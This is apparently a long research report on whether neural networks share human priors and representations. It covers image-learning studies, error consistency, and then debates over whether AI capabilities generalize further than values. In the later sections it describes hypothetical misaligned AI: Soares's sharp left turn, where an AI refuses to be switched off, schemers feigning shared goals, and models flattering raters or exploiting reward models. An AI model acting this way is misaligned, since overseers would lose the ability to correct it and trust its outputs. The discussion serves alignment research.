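For images, researchers usually compare people's and networks' learning directly. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had 91 people assign photographs to two cartoon dinosaurs with different tastes in gifts. One dinosaur might like metal objects and the other everything else. People had to work out the rule from feedback over 120 trials, and no photograph appeared twice. In a second task, 82 people made 60 choices between pairs of photographs and saw how many points each photograph was worth.

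The researchers then tested 86 pretrained networks. For each trial, they took a network's representations of the photographs so far, fitted a simple linear rule to the feedback, and used the rule to predict the choice that a person made next. They scored the predictions with McFadden's R²,

R² = 1 − L_model / L_random,

where L is the total log loss. A score of 0 means that the network predicts people's choices no better than guessing.

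All but one of the networks beat chance. Versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, took the top seven places in the sorting task and the top six in the points task. Larger networks predicted people's behavior better (a rank correlation of 0.48), and so did networks trained on more images (0.52).

CLIP's advantage could come from its huge training sets, which contain between 400 million and 2 billion images. Demircan and colleagues therefore compared networks trained on the same 15 million images, with and without captions. The networks trained with captions always predicted people better. This is decent evidence that language helps, although a picture with a caption also carries more information than the picture alone.

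The researchers defined the correct answers using the features "metallic", "food" and "animal", which they took from a model of how people judge the similarity of objects. A network that sorted the photographs correctly had therefore matched a human way of describing them, so we should expect accuracy and agreement with people to rise together here. The researchers also put the same linear rule on top of every network, so the experiment tests whether a network's representations make human rules easy to learn, not which rule the whole network would learn if several fitted.

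Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about size in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. They used three datasets of people's similarity judgments, from two kinds of task. In a common task of this type, people see three objects and pick the odd one out. The network's answer is the object left out when the two with the most similar representations are paired. A network's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it agreed with people, while its training data and objective had a much larger effect. Networks represented food and animals much as people do, but not objects related to royalty or sport. The researchers concluded that scale alone was unlikely to be enough to make networks represent objects as people do.

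Demircan and colleagues suggest that size mattered in their experiment because learning a rule demands more than judging similarity. That may be right, but many of the factors they measured are correlated in public models, and they could not train every combination needed to separate their effects. Both papers do report that the training material matters.

### Whether they make the same mistakes

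Two observers can both be right 90% of the time and fail on completely different pictures. Error consistency measures whether they fail on the same ones. It compares how often they are both right or both wrong, p_o, with how often this would happen by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If two observers are each right on 90% of pictures and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pictures. If they agree in this way on 91% instead, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would predict.

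*LAION-C* (2025), a test of image networks on out-of-distribution pictures, reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and networks. To interpret these numbers, we need to know how well people agree with each other. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares 20 models with people on questions about pictures. When people could take their time, an individual's errors matched those of the other participants with a κ of 0.51 or 0.63, depending on how the researchers presented the question. The best models reached only about 0.4. When people saw the picture briefly, their κ with each other dropped to 0.37 and 0.39, so the best models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other after a brief look.

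κ is also low whenever a model is much more accurate than people. Suppose people are right on 80% of pictures and a model on 99%. Even if people also get wrong every picture the model gets wrong, the two agree on only 81% of pictures, and they would agree on 79.4% by chance. The highest possible κ is then about 0.08. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low error consistency in earlier work.

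In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on silhouettes, which show an object's shape but not its texture, that ten people had also named. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those had error consistency with people as high as that between one person and another. Those four were all commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human level. Several other commercial models were just as accurate as the top four but made less human-like errors, so the limit on κ can't explain the whole gap.

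Agreement also depended heavily on the task. Athreya and Malladi included three other tests, such as picking the odd colour out of three, and the rankings of models on different tests correlated at only 0.15 to 0.62. A model that groups colours as people do might not do the same with objects. So we shouldn't expect one score to measure how human a network's prior is, and a high score on silhouettes is very weak evidence of how a model would extend a moral rule.

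Models also fail on questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 such questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The same five averaged 86% when a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

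The researchers built the questions from ones that at least one recent model had failed, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. They do show a problem with comparing errors on a single try. If a model gets a question right once and wrong the next time, part of its apparent difference from people is just inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text, so it probably won't remove all of these failures.

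### Whether better models become more human

For about a decade, image networks became more like people and other primates as they became more accurate. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) argues that this trend has stopped and may have reversed.

Two of their three comparisons use recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The researchers fit a linear model that predicts neurons' responses from a network's internal activity, then test it on new recordings. The best networks matched the neurons more closely as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they accounted for around half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above 70%, more accurate networks did worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, matched the neurons no better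 than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

The third comparison covers which parts of a picture matter to people and to networks. In an online game, people highlighted the regions they thought would help someone recognise an object. Linsley and colleagues compared maps of these regions with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best match was a network trained to resist adversarial changes, which captured about half of the variation in people's maps. Networks more accurate than this one matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

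Other researchers have found that the old trend continues. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with recordings of brain activity and found that better models generally matched the brain better, even as their scores approached the top of the benchmarks. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) found that the match keeps improving with accuracy, but more slowly among more accurate models.

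These results may conflict less than they seem to. The 2026 paper counts a network as highly accurate from 40% upwards, while Linsley and colleagues see the decline begin at about 70%. The match to neurons could rise on average across networks above 40% and still fall among the most accurate ones. The studies also use different networks and recordings, and Linsley and colleagues draw their trend lines only through the networks that best match the neurons at each level of accuracy.

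The choice of measure matters even more. Demircan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.48 between their own scores and agreement with the maps from the online game. Networks that relied on the same pixels as people tended to be worse at predicting which rules people would learn, so a developer who improved one measure of agreement with people could easily make the other worse. The learning tasks seem more relevant to how a network extends its training, since they test new cases rather than where in a picture the evidence lies.

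### Whether agreement helps a network learn

If people's representations fit the world well, a network that shares them should need fewer examples. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) worked out how much sharing them should matter. They measured representational alignment, the degree to which a model and people judge the same items to be similar.

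In their model, a teacher describes a new object to a student through comparisons such as "it is more like a wolf than a chair". If the student sees similarity differently, some of these comparisons will be wrong from the student's point of view. Let ε be the fraction on which they disagree. Each comparison then carries only

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of comparisons the student needs is proportional to 1/C. With 10% disagreement, the student needs about 1.9 times as many as with none. With 25% disagreement it needs 5.3 times as many, and with 50% no number is enough.

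But if they disagree on 90% of comparisons, the student can reverse everything it receives and do as well as if they disagreed on only 10%. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with better performance at very high and very low alignment than in between.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths looked for this curve in 491 image networks, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. The most aligned networks were much better than the others at learning new categories from 1 to 80 examples each. The table shows average accuracy on three harder versions of ImageNet for the five most aligned networks, the five closest to average alignment, and the five least aligned, using one of the paper's three measures of alignment.

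| Test pictures | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs that fool most networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The curve does have the predicted shape, but I doubt that the theory explains it.

The bottom of the U is at 50% agreement, or chance, in the theory, but at the average alignment of the 491 networks in the experiment. That average is very probably above chance, because the networks were trained on photographs of everyday objects. For the theory to apply, the least aligned networks would also have to reverse human judgments, and they don't. Some of them may have good representations that differ from people's. All the versions of a network called BEiT, for instance, had very low alignment but learned well from few examples.

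The benefit of high alignment is better supported. It remained after the researchers corrected for each network's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, although alignment then had a correlation of only about 0.15 to 0.24 with performance on the harder pictures. Alignment also predicted performance less well on tasks unlike the ones used to measure it, such as reading handwritten digits.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient for learning well from limited data, but not necessary. They assume that people can solve the task easily. For problems such as protein folding, where human representations don't help, they recommend aligning a network with the laws that govern the system. In this report's terms, agreement with people makes a network more accurate when people's priors fit the world.

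### Agreement by copying

Most of the networks in these experiments learned from material that people made. GPT-4 learned from human predictions and explanations, CLIP from human captions, and many image networks from human labels. The networks may therefore agree with people because they have copied people's answers, without sharing whatever leads people to those answers.

Language models are especially hard to test. Psychologists had published the human results on coin flips, causes and everyday quantities years before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so its training text may have included the experiments. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how a model learns human-like priors from human text.

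Copying can't easily explain all the agreement on images. Networks trained on pictures without labels or captions could also predict people's choices in the dinosaur task. But people chose what to photograph, and adding captions improved the predictions, as we would expect if copying explained part of the agreement.

How a network came to agree with people may not matter on familiar questions, because the agreement is real even if it came from imitation. It matters on questions that people have not yet answered, because the network has no human answers to copy. Zhu and Griffiths suggest using a model's priors as a first guess at people's priors where nobody has measured them, and they did this with GPT-4's expectations about superhuman AI and a colony on Mars. This works only if the agreement extends beyond the questions on which they could check it.

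After a model's training has ended, researchers could test this by writing new situations and collecting people's answers to them. They would also need to choose situations where people's intuitions differ from the recorded facts, as with the pharaohs, because otherwise a model could match people just by being right.

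## Why facts correct a learner and values may not

GPT-4's expectations about pharaohs were more accurate than people's, probably because it had read records of real reigns. Such records can correct a learner no matter what it expected at first. Several writers on AI safety argue that nothing corrects a learner's values in the same way, so its skills will carry over to new situations better than its values will. Others argue almost the reverse. In this debate, a system's capabilities are its knowledge and skills, and its alignment is how well its goals match what people want from it.

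### Two mistakes a model could learn

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, compares two flaws a model might pick up in training. In the first, the model learns from an accident in the data that answers to logarithm problems usually start with the digit 2. It later uses such an answer in a program that simulates a suspension bridge, and the program gives bad results. The error gets in the way of whatever the model is trying to do, so the model has a reason to look for it. It can then find the faulty habit and stop relying on it.

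In the second case, the people who rate the model's answers have a slight weakness for flattery. The model learns to value seeming nice and making people depend on it. It may later notice these desires, but they don't make any of its predictions fail. It could decide to get rid of them, but it would make that decision using the values it already has.

Suppose a learner's prior favours a wrong belief over the right one by 99 to 1, and each new observation is three times as likely if the right belief is true. By Bayes' theorem, five observations multiply the odds of the right belief by 3⁵ = 243, which puts it ahead by about 2.5 to 1. Now suppose that two values fit the training examples equally well and the prior favours the wrong one by 99 to 1. Observing more bridges or planets leaves these odds unchanged, because the observations are equally likely whichever value is right. Changing the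 odds would take new evidence of what people intended, such as ratings of a case where the two values lead to different actions.

What people want is also a fact, and training can correct a model that predicts it badly. But a model can accurately predict what people want without having the same goals, just as a con artist may understand a victim's wishes very well without sharing them.

### The conclusion that Yudkowsky and Soares draw

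Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). When a learner has a wrong belief, Yudkowsky wrote, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". A faulty way of forming beliefs also causes errors, so training fixes it. There is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, so many kinds of training lead towards it. But many sets of goals are consistent, and nothing in reality corrects goals that fit the training cases and go wrong elsewhere. Yudkowsky concluded that capabilities generalize further than alignment once they start to generalize far.

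In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into from many directions. Systems in the well can still have different goals, and no similar well pulls those goals towards what people want. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many games and simulations until it follows instructions, lets people switch it off and answers moral questions correctly. The AI then becomes able to master fields far beyond its training, which he calls a sharp left turn. It keeps its skills but is no longer willing to be switched off, because that would interfere with almost any goal.

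The Goodfire essay adds that careless training can still produce skill. If a developer mixed up two files and trained a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, the model would still learn something useful. Careless training in values has no such benefit. The essay also expresses doubt that a simplicity bias would help with values. The simplest program that fits the training data probably contains a good description of the world, because the world is fairly simple. But the simplest program that earns the highest ratings probably won't have the goals the raters meant to reward, because it has to follow the ratings wherever they differ from the raters' intentions.

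Soares predicted that models would get better at moral questions before a sharp left turn, and said he would not count such improvement as evidence against his view. He admitted that this was inconvenient, since sceptics might get little warning. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to later work by Yudkowsky and Soares, complains that they offer no theory that data could refute. This complaint is fair when applied to the sharp left turn, but has less force against the point about feedback, which concerns how training already works.

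### What a proof checker adds

Mathematics is the clearest example of outside correction. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) notes that both proofs came with Lean versions. The checker rejects any wrong step, however convincing it looks to the model or its developers. Developers can also use the checker to train a model, which attempts thousands of proofs and learns from the ones that pass.

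Nobody can write a similar checker for what people would endorse. A program can check whether an action follows a written rule, but people have to decide whether the rule is right, and they may reject its result in a case they didn't foresee. Lean has a small version of this problem, because it can't check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. For values, writing a rule that matches what people would endorse is most of the difficulty. Developers mostly use human ratings instead, and a model can flatter the raters or give them answers too complicated to judge.

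### Three explanations for a cup of tea

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to determine what a person wants. So if no program can check values directly, a model can't work them out just by watching what people do.

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee. The obvious explanation is that they like tea and choose sensibly, but they might also dislike tea and choose whatever they like least, or have no preference and always take tea out of habit. The table gives each drink a number for how much the person likes it.

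| Explanation | Tea | Coffee | How the person chooses | Result | What we should serve them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher number | Tea | Tea |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower number | Tea | Coffee |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea regardless | Tea | Either |

All three explanations predict the choice perfectly, but they disagree about what would please the person. Watching for longer doesn't settle which is right. If the person drinks tea in the morning and coffee after lunch, the rational explanation scores each of those choices 1, the perverse explanation scores each −1, and the habit explanation describes a slightly longer habit.

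In general, a reward function R says how good each action is in each situation, and a policy π says what the person does in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's good sense and all of their biases. An explanation fits the behaviour if

p(R) = π.

For any reward function R, there is a planner that maps R to π. One such planner ignores R and always returns π, like the tea drinker's habit. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

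A machine that infers the wrong reward function could serve a person very badly. Its regret is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that its chosen policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine chooses, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Every reward function fits the person's behaviour, so the machine can't rule that one out.

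### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

This resembles the no free lunch theorem, and the usual way around it is to assume that simpler explanations are more likely. Most people would probably reject the perverse tea drinker for this reason, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours the wrong explanations.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. Any explanation that fits must contain at least about as much information as the policy, because we can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. The three kinds of explanation in the table need hardly anything more, since we can write each one as the policy plus a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does, then choose the action with the highest reward".

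The rational explanation happens to be sensible for one cup of tea, but it is absurd for a whole life because it treats everything the person does as exactly what they wanted. If someone mistakes salt for sugar, it implies that they wanted salty tea. A sensible explanation has to separate mistakes from wishes, which takes extra information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

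Suppose, for illustration, that the policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, the short instruction takes 50, and the facts about which actions are mistakes take 1,000. The absurd explanation is then 950 bits shorter than the sensible one. A prior that halves an explanation's probability with each extra bit makes the absurd one 2⁹⁵⁰ times as probable.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation of someone's behavior from its opposite. A mostly rational person with reward function R would act exactly like a mostly perverse person with reward function −R, and the second explanation needs only two extra minus signs.

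### Objections to the theorem

The proof that behaviour fits any reward function needs almost no assumptions, but the argument about simplicity needs several. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, one in which operations such as taking the highest number have short programs. They also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones. They point out that people's views of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, and conclude that these views must contain information that isn't in the behaviour. That seems plausible to me, but it is the least secure step in the argument.

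Critics have suggested other measures of simplicity, but each still allows absurd explanations. Penalising explanations that take a long time to run does not exclude the habit explanation, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because one of the two is already trivial in each absurd explanation. Requiring the two to be about equally complex rules out all three absurd explanations, but it allows mixtures of them, such as one in which a person acts from habit in half of all situations and is perfectly rational in the rest.

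A more promising idea is to examine the calculation behind a person's action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but the calculation is different. An observer who could read the calculation could tell which motive she had if they knew what each part of it stood for, but working that out in a human brain is itself a hard problem.

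Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, would object to the picture of a planner that serves a fixed reward function. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described people and models as moving from one goal to another depending on the context. If he is right, there is no single reward function to find, and a machine meant to help would still have to choose which of a person's passing goals to serve.

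The most obvious objection is that people work out each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which actions count as mistakes. These assumptions are part of the human prior. They go beyond simplicity, and people can't have learned them from behaviour alone. A language model may have learned them from its training text, which often describes people who make mistakes, change their minds or regret what they did. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the model would then succeed because it interprets behaviour as people do.

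### The case that values reach further than skills

Pope gave an example of the opposite view in the interview. Nobody knows which 20 proteins would come first in a recipe for building molecular machines out of biological parts, but we already know that those machines shouldn't take anyone apart. We can judge an outcome long before anyone can bring it about, so a model that has learned to judge as we do could judge outcomes well beyond its own ability to produce them.

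In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge (2024) defends the same conclusion and gives several reasons to think that judging is easier than producing. Developers who train a language model on human ratings often use a reward model to predict those ratings. The reward model can be just a small layer on top of a large language model, so a network that understands the world seems to need little more in order to judge. People also write about values constantly, and a language model learns about them along with everything else. Finally, young children know what they want well before they can get it.

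Values also allow a kind of caution that skills don't. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it, but an engineer who is unsure how to build a bridge can't build one by assuming that every design will collapse.

Millidge also points out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. This comparison is less convincing, because a proof is easy to check only when there is an exact standard for what counts as one. People may judge a proposed future quickly but wrongly, and no program can detect the error.

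Millidge accepts that developers still have to choose which values to teach, and he doesn't claim to fully understand how to make a system act on them. He also warns that a system that tries hard to score well on a reward model may find cases that the reward model wrongly rates highly. This is a serious limit because a powerful system would search for such cases in exactly the situations the ratings didn't cover.

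Pope's second argument is that a shortage of good judges would hold back skills too. Programs could far surpass people at Go because the rules determine who wins each game. When someone designs a molecular machine without doing experiments, neither people nor the training process can tell a good design from a bad one. An AI would need experiments to improve, and people could use the same results to judge its plans. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, replied that skill at learning from evidence carries over between fields. Pope agreed, but said that the AI would still need data from each new field. Systems such as AlphaProof fit his argument, since a program can judge results in mathematics.

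They also disagreed about which values are simple for a network to learn. Pope said that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. "Always be honest" fits this description better than "be honest unless nobody would notice", because the second rule depends on small clues about whether anyone would notice. Filan answered that "do whatever people rate highly" is simple too, and that an honest network would need an exception for every case where the ratings are wrong. Pope accepted that training pushes networks towards highly rated behaviour, but he expected them to repeat the kinds of thinking that had earned high ratings rather than pursue ratings for their own sake.

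A network may understand a value without acting on it. In the same interview, Pope pointed out that a language model can have a good internal concept of whether one sentence follows from another and still rely on shared words after fine-tuning, as some of the copies of BERT did. A network could likewise understand what people value but act on a cruder feature that earned the same ratings. But this outcome isn't inevitable, and OpenAI reports that training a model on beneficial traits improved its behaviour well outside the training situations.

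### Evolution and the counting of possible goals

Soares supports his argument with an analogy to evolution, which selected people for how well they passed on their genes but gave them appetites for food and sex, not a wish to have as many descendants as possible. When people became clever enough, they invented condoms, because their skills had carried over to the modern world but evolution's "goal" had not.

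Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution is a poor model of AI training. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, so Pope sees no similar untapped gain that could cause a sudden jump in AI skills.

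Pope also rejects the comparison between ancient and modern people. Modern people learn from birth in modern surroundings, so their behaviour is not an example of a system trained in one environment and failing in another. Pope expects most current alignment methods to keep working as capabilities improve, though he thinks the risk is greater when AIs choose or write their own training data.

These are good reasons to distrust the analogy, but they don't rebut Yudkowsky's point about feedback, which doesn't depend on human evolution.

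Another common argument is that a huge number of goals would fit any set of training examples and people would be happy with only a few of them, so a network will probably end up with a bad one. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack a version of this argument about schemers, AIs that pretend to share people's goals while pursuing their own. By the same reasoning, networks should memorise their training data and fail on anything new, which usually doesn't happen. In the Boolean experiment by Mingard and colleagues, for example, networks with a strong simplicity bias did well on simple targets, although a function picked at random from those that fitted the examples would not have.

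*Counting arguments in AI safety* uses a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand to explain the problem with counting goals. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until we say how we choose the chord, and in the same way, we can't count goals without saying how training selects them.

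A commenter on that post replied that friendly goals are very unlikely under almost any way of choosing goals, unless we build in a lot of specific information. The post's author answered that this argument just counts ways of choosing. He or she pointed out that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution reliably produces legs. The author still accepted that counting gives some evidence, but said this evidence is weaker the less the count resembles how developers actually train a system.

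I think the critics are right that we can learn little from counting possible rules alone, because a network's prior is far from uniform, and pretraining on human text makes it even less uniform. But the prior may still favour the wrong rules. Mingard and colleagues' networks succeeded because the targets were simple for them, and we don't yet know whether a network's prior also favours the rules that describe what people want.

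### Systems that change their own situation

Byrnes accepts that people can have firm opinions about things nobody can do yet. He has no idea how to make a super-plague, for example, but he is against making one. But he thinks the dispute depends partly on how much an AI does without supervision. Science advances when people come up with ideas, select the good ones and build on them. If people do the selecting, they can also say what they think of each new option as it appears, whereas an AI that does all three steps by itself will produce options that nobody has had the chance to judge.

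Such an AI causes its own distribution shift. Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who built human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on their genes. She gave them a taste for sugar and an urge to explore, which both served that goal at the time. When she comes back today, she finds that they have invented ice cream, video games and birth control, and so changed their own environment. Experiments and checks for consistency kept correcting their ideas as they did this, but nothing kept their drives in line with what Ev had intended.

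Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a bad analogy, so he tells the story with a designer instead. One of Pope's objections still applies, because each modern person has learned afresh in modern surroundings. The story is therefore a better guide to AIs that keep learning as they work than to models that stop learning after training.

Human mathematicians built their whole subject without proof checkers, relying on a sense of which ideas are plausible. Byrnes argued that the AIs of the time could not do this, though he warned that his remarks about AI might soon be out of date. Models trained on problems with known answers got better at new problems in science and mathematics, but he had heard that they got slightly worse at poetry.

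Law, politics and moral philosophy have no proof checkers. A model with good judgment of its own might still make progress in these fields by looking for consistent views. But if Yudkowsky is right that many sets of values are consistent, this search would not lead it to the set that people hold.

Byrnes considers several ways things could still go well. People could stay involved at every step, but he expects developers to build systems that work without them. An AI's good motives might survive however much it learns, which he thinks is possible but not safe to assume. Developers might also give an AI the right goal directly and inspect its thinking with tools that Ev lacked. Overall, he is mostly pessimistic but not very confident.

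He also doubts that following people's preferences would be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses that he thinks carries far more risk than benefit, and an AI that simply did what people wanted would help them do it. An AI that questioned their preferences might do better, but it could no longer use them as its guide. "Agreement with people" can therefore mean doing what they want now or what they would want after more thought, and the two may call for different actions.

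### What facts and values require of a prior

On questions of fact, a network only needs to fit the world. A hurricane forecast is no worse if meteorologists find the network's reasoning bizarre, and if the network's predictions are wrong, data from the next storms will show the error.

When human judgment defines a value, a network has to agree with people as well as model the world accurately. It needs the accurate model because a system that doesn't know what its actions will cause can't reliably do what anyone wants. But two networks with the same accurate model could rank the possible outcomes in opposite orders, and observing the outcomes would not reveal which ranking people intended. If human values are categories that any good model of the world contains, the network may learn the right ranking along with the facts. It would still have to act on that ranking in cases that nobody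 has rated, where its prior has to extend people's judgments the way they would.

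## Whether human values are categories that a good world model would contain

A network that predicts people well needs some model of what they care about, so it might acquire a concept of human values before anyone tries to teach it one. How likely this is depends partly on whether any good model of the world would contain that concept. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, any good model would contain many of the abstractions people use, meaning concepts such as "tree" that summarise a lot of detail.

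In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: that many kinds of learners in the same world will arrive at roughly the same abstractions, that people mostly use these abstractions too, and that they come from information that still matters at a distance.

### Why learners might share concepts

The exact position of each molecule in a tree has no effect on someone across a field, because the air in between removes any trace of it. The tree's size and species do have an effect, and they also give information about other trees. A learner that has to predict distant things can therefore ignore the molecules and keep only summary properties such as size and species. Similarly, a water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation.

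Wentworth's telephone theorem makes this more precise. Imagine a series of shells around an object, each enclosing the last, such that the object can affect what lies outside a shell only through that shell. Information about the object can disappear between one shell and the next, but it can't come back:

I(X; M₁) ≥ I(X; M₂) ≥ I(X; M₃) ≥ …

X is the state of the object, Mₙ is the state of the nth shell, and I(X; Mₙ) is their mutual information, which measures how much an observer could learn about the object from that shell. These amounts can't fall below zero, so they level off. The information that remains by then must pass from shell to shell almost perfectly, and the rest fades. If noise flips a yes-or-no signal 1% of the time at each of 200 shells, an observer outside the last shell will guess the original signal correctly only about 51% of the time.

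The hypothesis would also explain how babies learn words. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit pictures into apples and other things, yet a baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. Babies must start with some idea of which groupings words are likely to refer to, and Wentworth thinks natural abstractions supply it.

The theorem is about the physical world, and Wentworth said in the interview that his mathematics did not yet deal with agents explicitly. The information that reaches a distant observer can also depend on where the observer is. Daniel Filan, the host, imagined a house with one antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* and another that broadcasts the residents' heart rates in a different direction. Observers on the two sides would learn different things about the house. Similarly, a network trained on text receives only what people chose to write down.

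### Containing a concept without being able to use it

Even if the world's structure favours certain concepts, a model may contain them in a form that nobody can use directly. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, imagines a simulation of every molecule in a forest. The simulation would predict everything trees do, and in that sense it contains them. But no part of it represents "tree", so counting the trees would first require a rule for telling which molecules belong to one.

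Neural networks are often easier to use than a model that tracks every molecule. Researchers have found networks, trained only to predict their data, in which a single unit or one direction in the space of unit activities responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because real networks don't have the resources to track every molecule, so they have to work with summaries.

A molecular simulation of a person would predict all their choices, but nobody could use it to direct a machine to pursue that person's values without first working out which patterns of molecules make up those values. Wentworth argued that "human" is a natural abstraction like "tree", and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

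One commenter doubted that such a representation would match the concept it seemed to represent. The "tree" unit in Wentworth's illustration might respond to anything green. A "values" unit might likewise respond to smiles, presses of a reward button or money in the bank, which could all correlate with human values in the training data.

### The point of view of the universe

Ben Pace, another commenter under *Alignment By Default*, doubted that networks would share our categories at all. Wentworth had proposed a quick test for whether a concept is a natural abstraction. It passes if people can usually tell what someone means by it from a few examples, without a definition. Human values seemed to pass, but evolutionary fitness probably did not, because people often get it wrong without the definition. Pace objected that what seems simple to people may not be simple. "Thor caused the thunder"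 sounds simpler than Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, but the equations are simpler in an absolute sense, and they are true.

Wentworth answered that people predict much better than they explain. Someone who has seen five pictures of trees can find the trees among five new pictures, even if a debate about what a tree is would confuse them. Pace replied that the mathematics of quantum mechanics is simple, but that Pace could not reliably tell real quantum experiments from invented ones. Pace expected machine learning systems "to take the point of view of the universe" rather than learn our natural categories.

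Wentworth replied that he meant everyday matters, such as whether a push will open a door or whether January will be colder than June. He wrote that people's priors aren't great, but that in most such matters they have more than enough data to make up for that. Prediction tends to fail where people have little experience or the data are mostly noise, and he added that a learner's prior matters most in those cases.

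This is a good answer for doors and trees, because once a network and a person have both seen plenty of them, their different priors hardly matter. It is less reassuring about value generalization, since by Wentworth's account the prior matters most where experience is scarce.

Another commenter under the post gave the prior a larger role. Brains and image networks both have a concept of a tree, and neither has a concept of "head or thumb but not any other body part". The commenter attributed this to both the world and inductive biases, such as expecting patterns to recur and to stay in one region of space and time. A network without these biases might form different concepts from the same world. Wentworth later wrote that data should swamp the prior for an extremely wide range of priors.

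### The things people value and the values themselves

In reply to that comment, Wentworth distinguished human values from the things people value. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about quantum fields. He was fairly confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but much less confident that human values are. In a later discussion he put the claim about the things people care about, together with the hypothesis itself, at 85% or more, and said that his earlier 70% had referred to the same claim. In the 2020 post, however, the 70% was for human values themselves, so the two figures don't show that he became more confident that networks will find our values.

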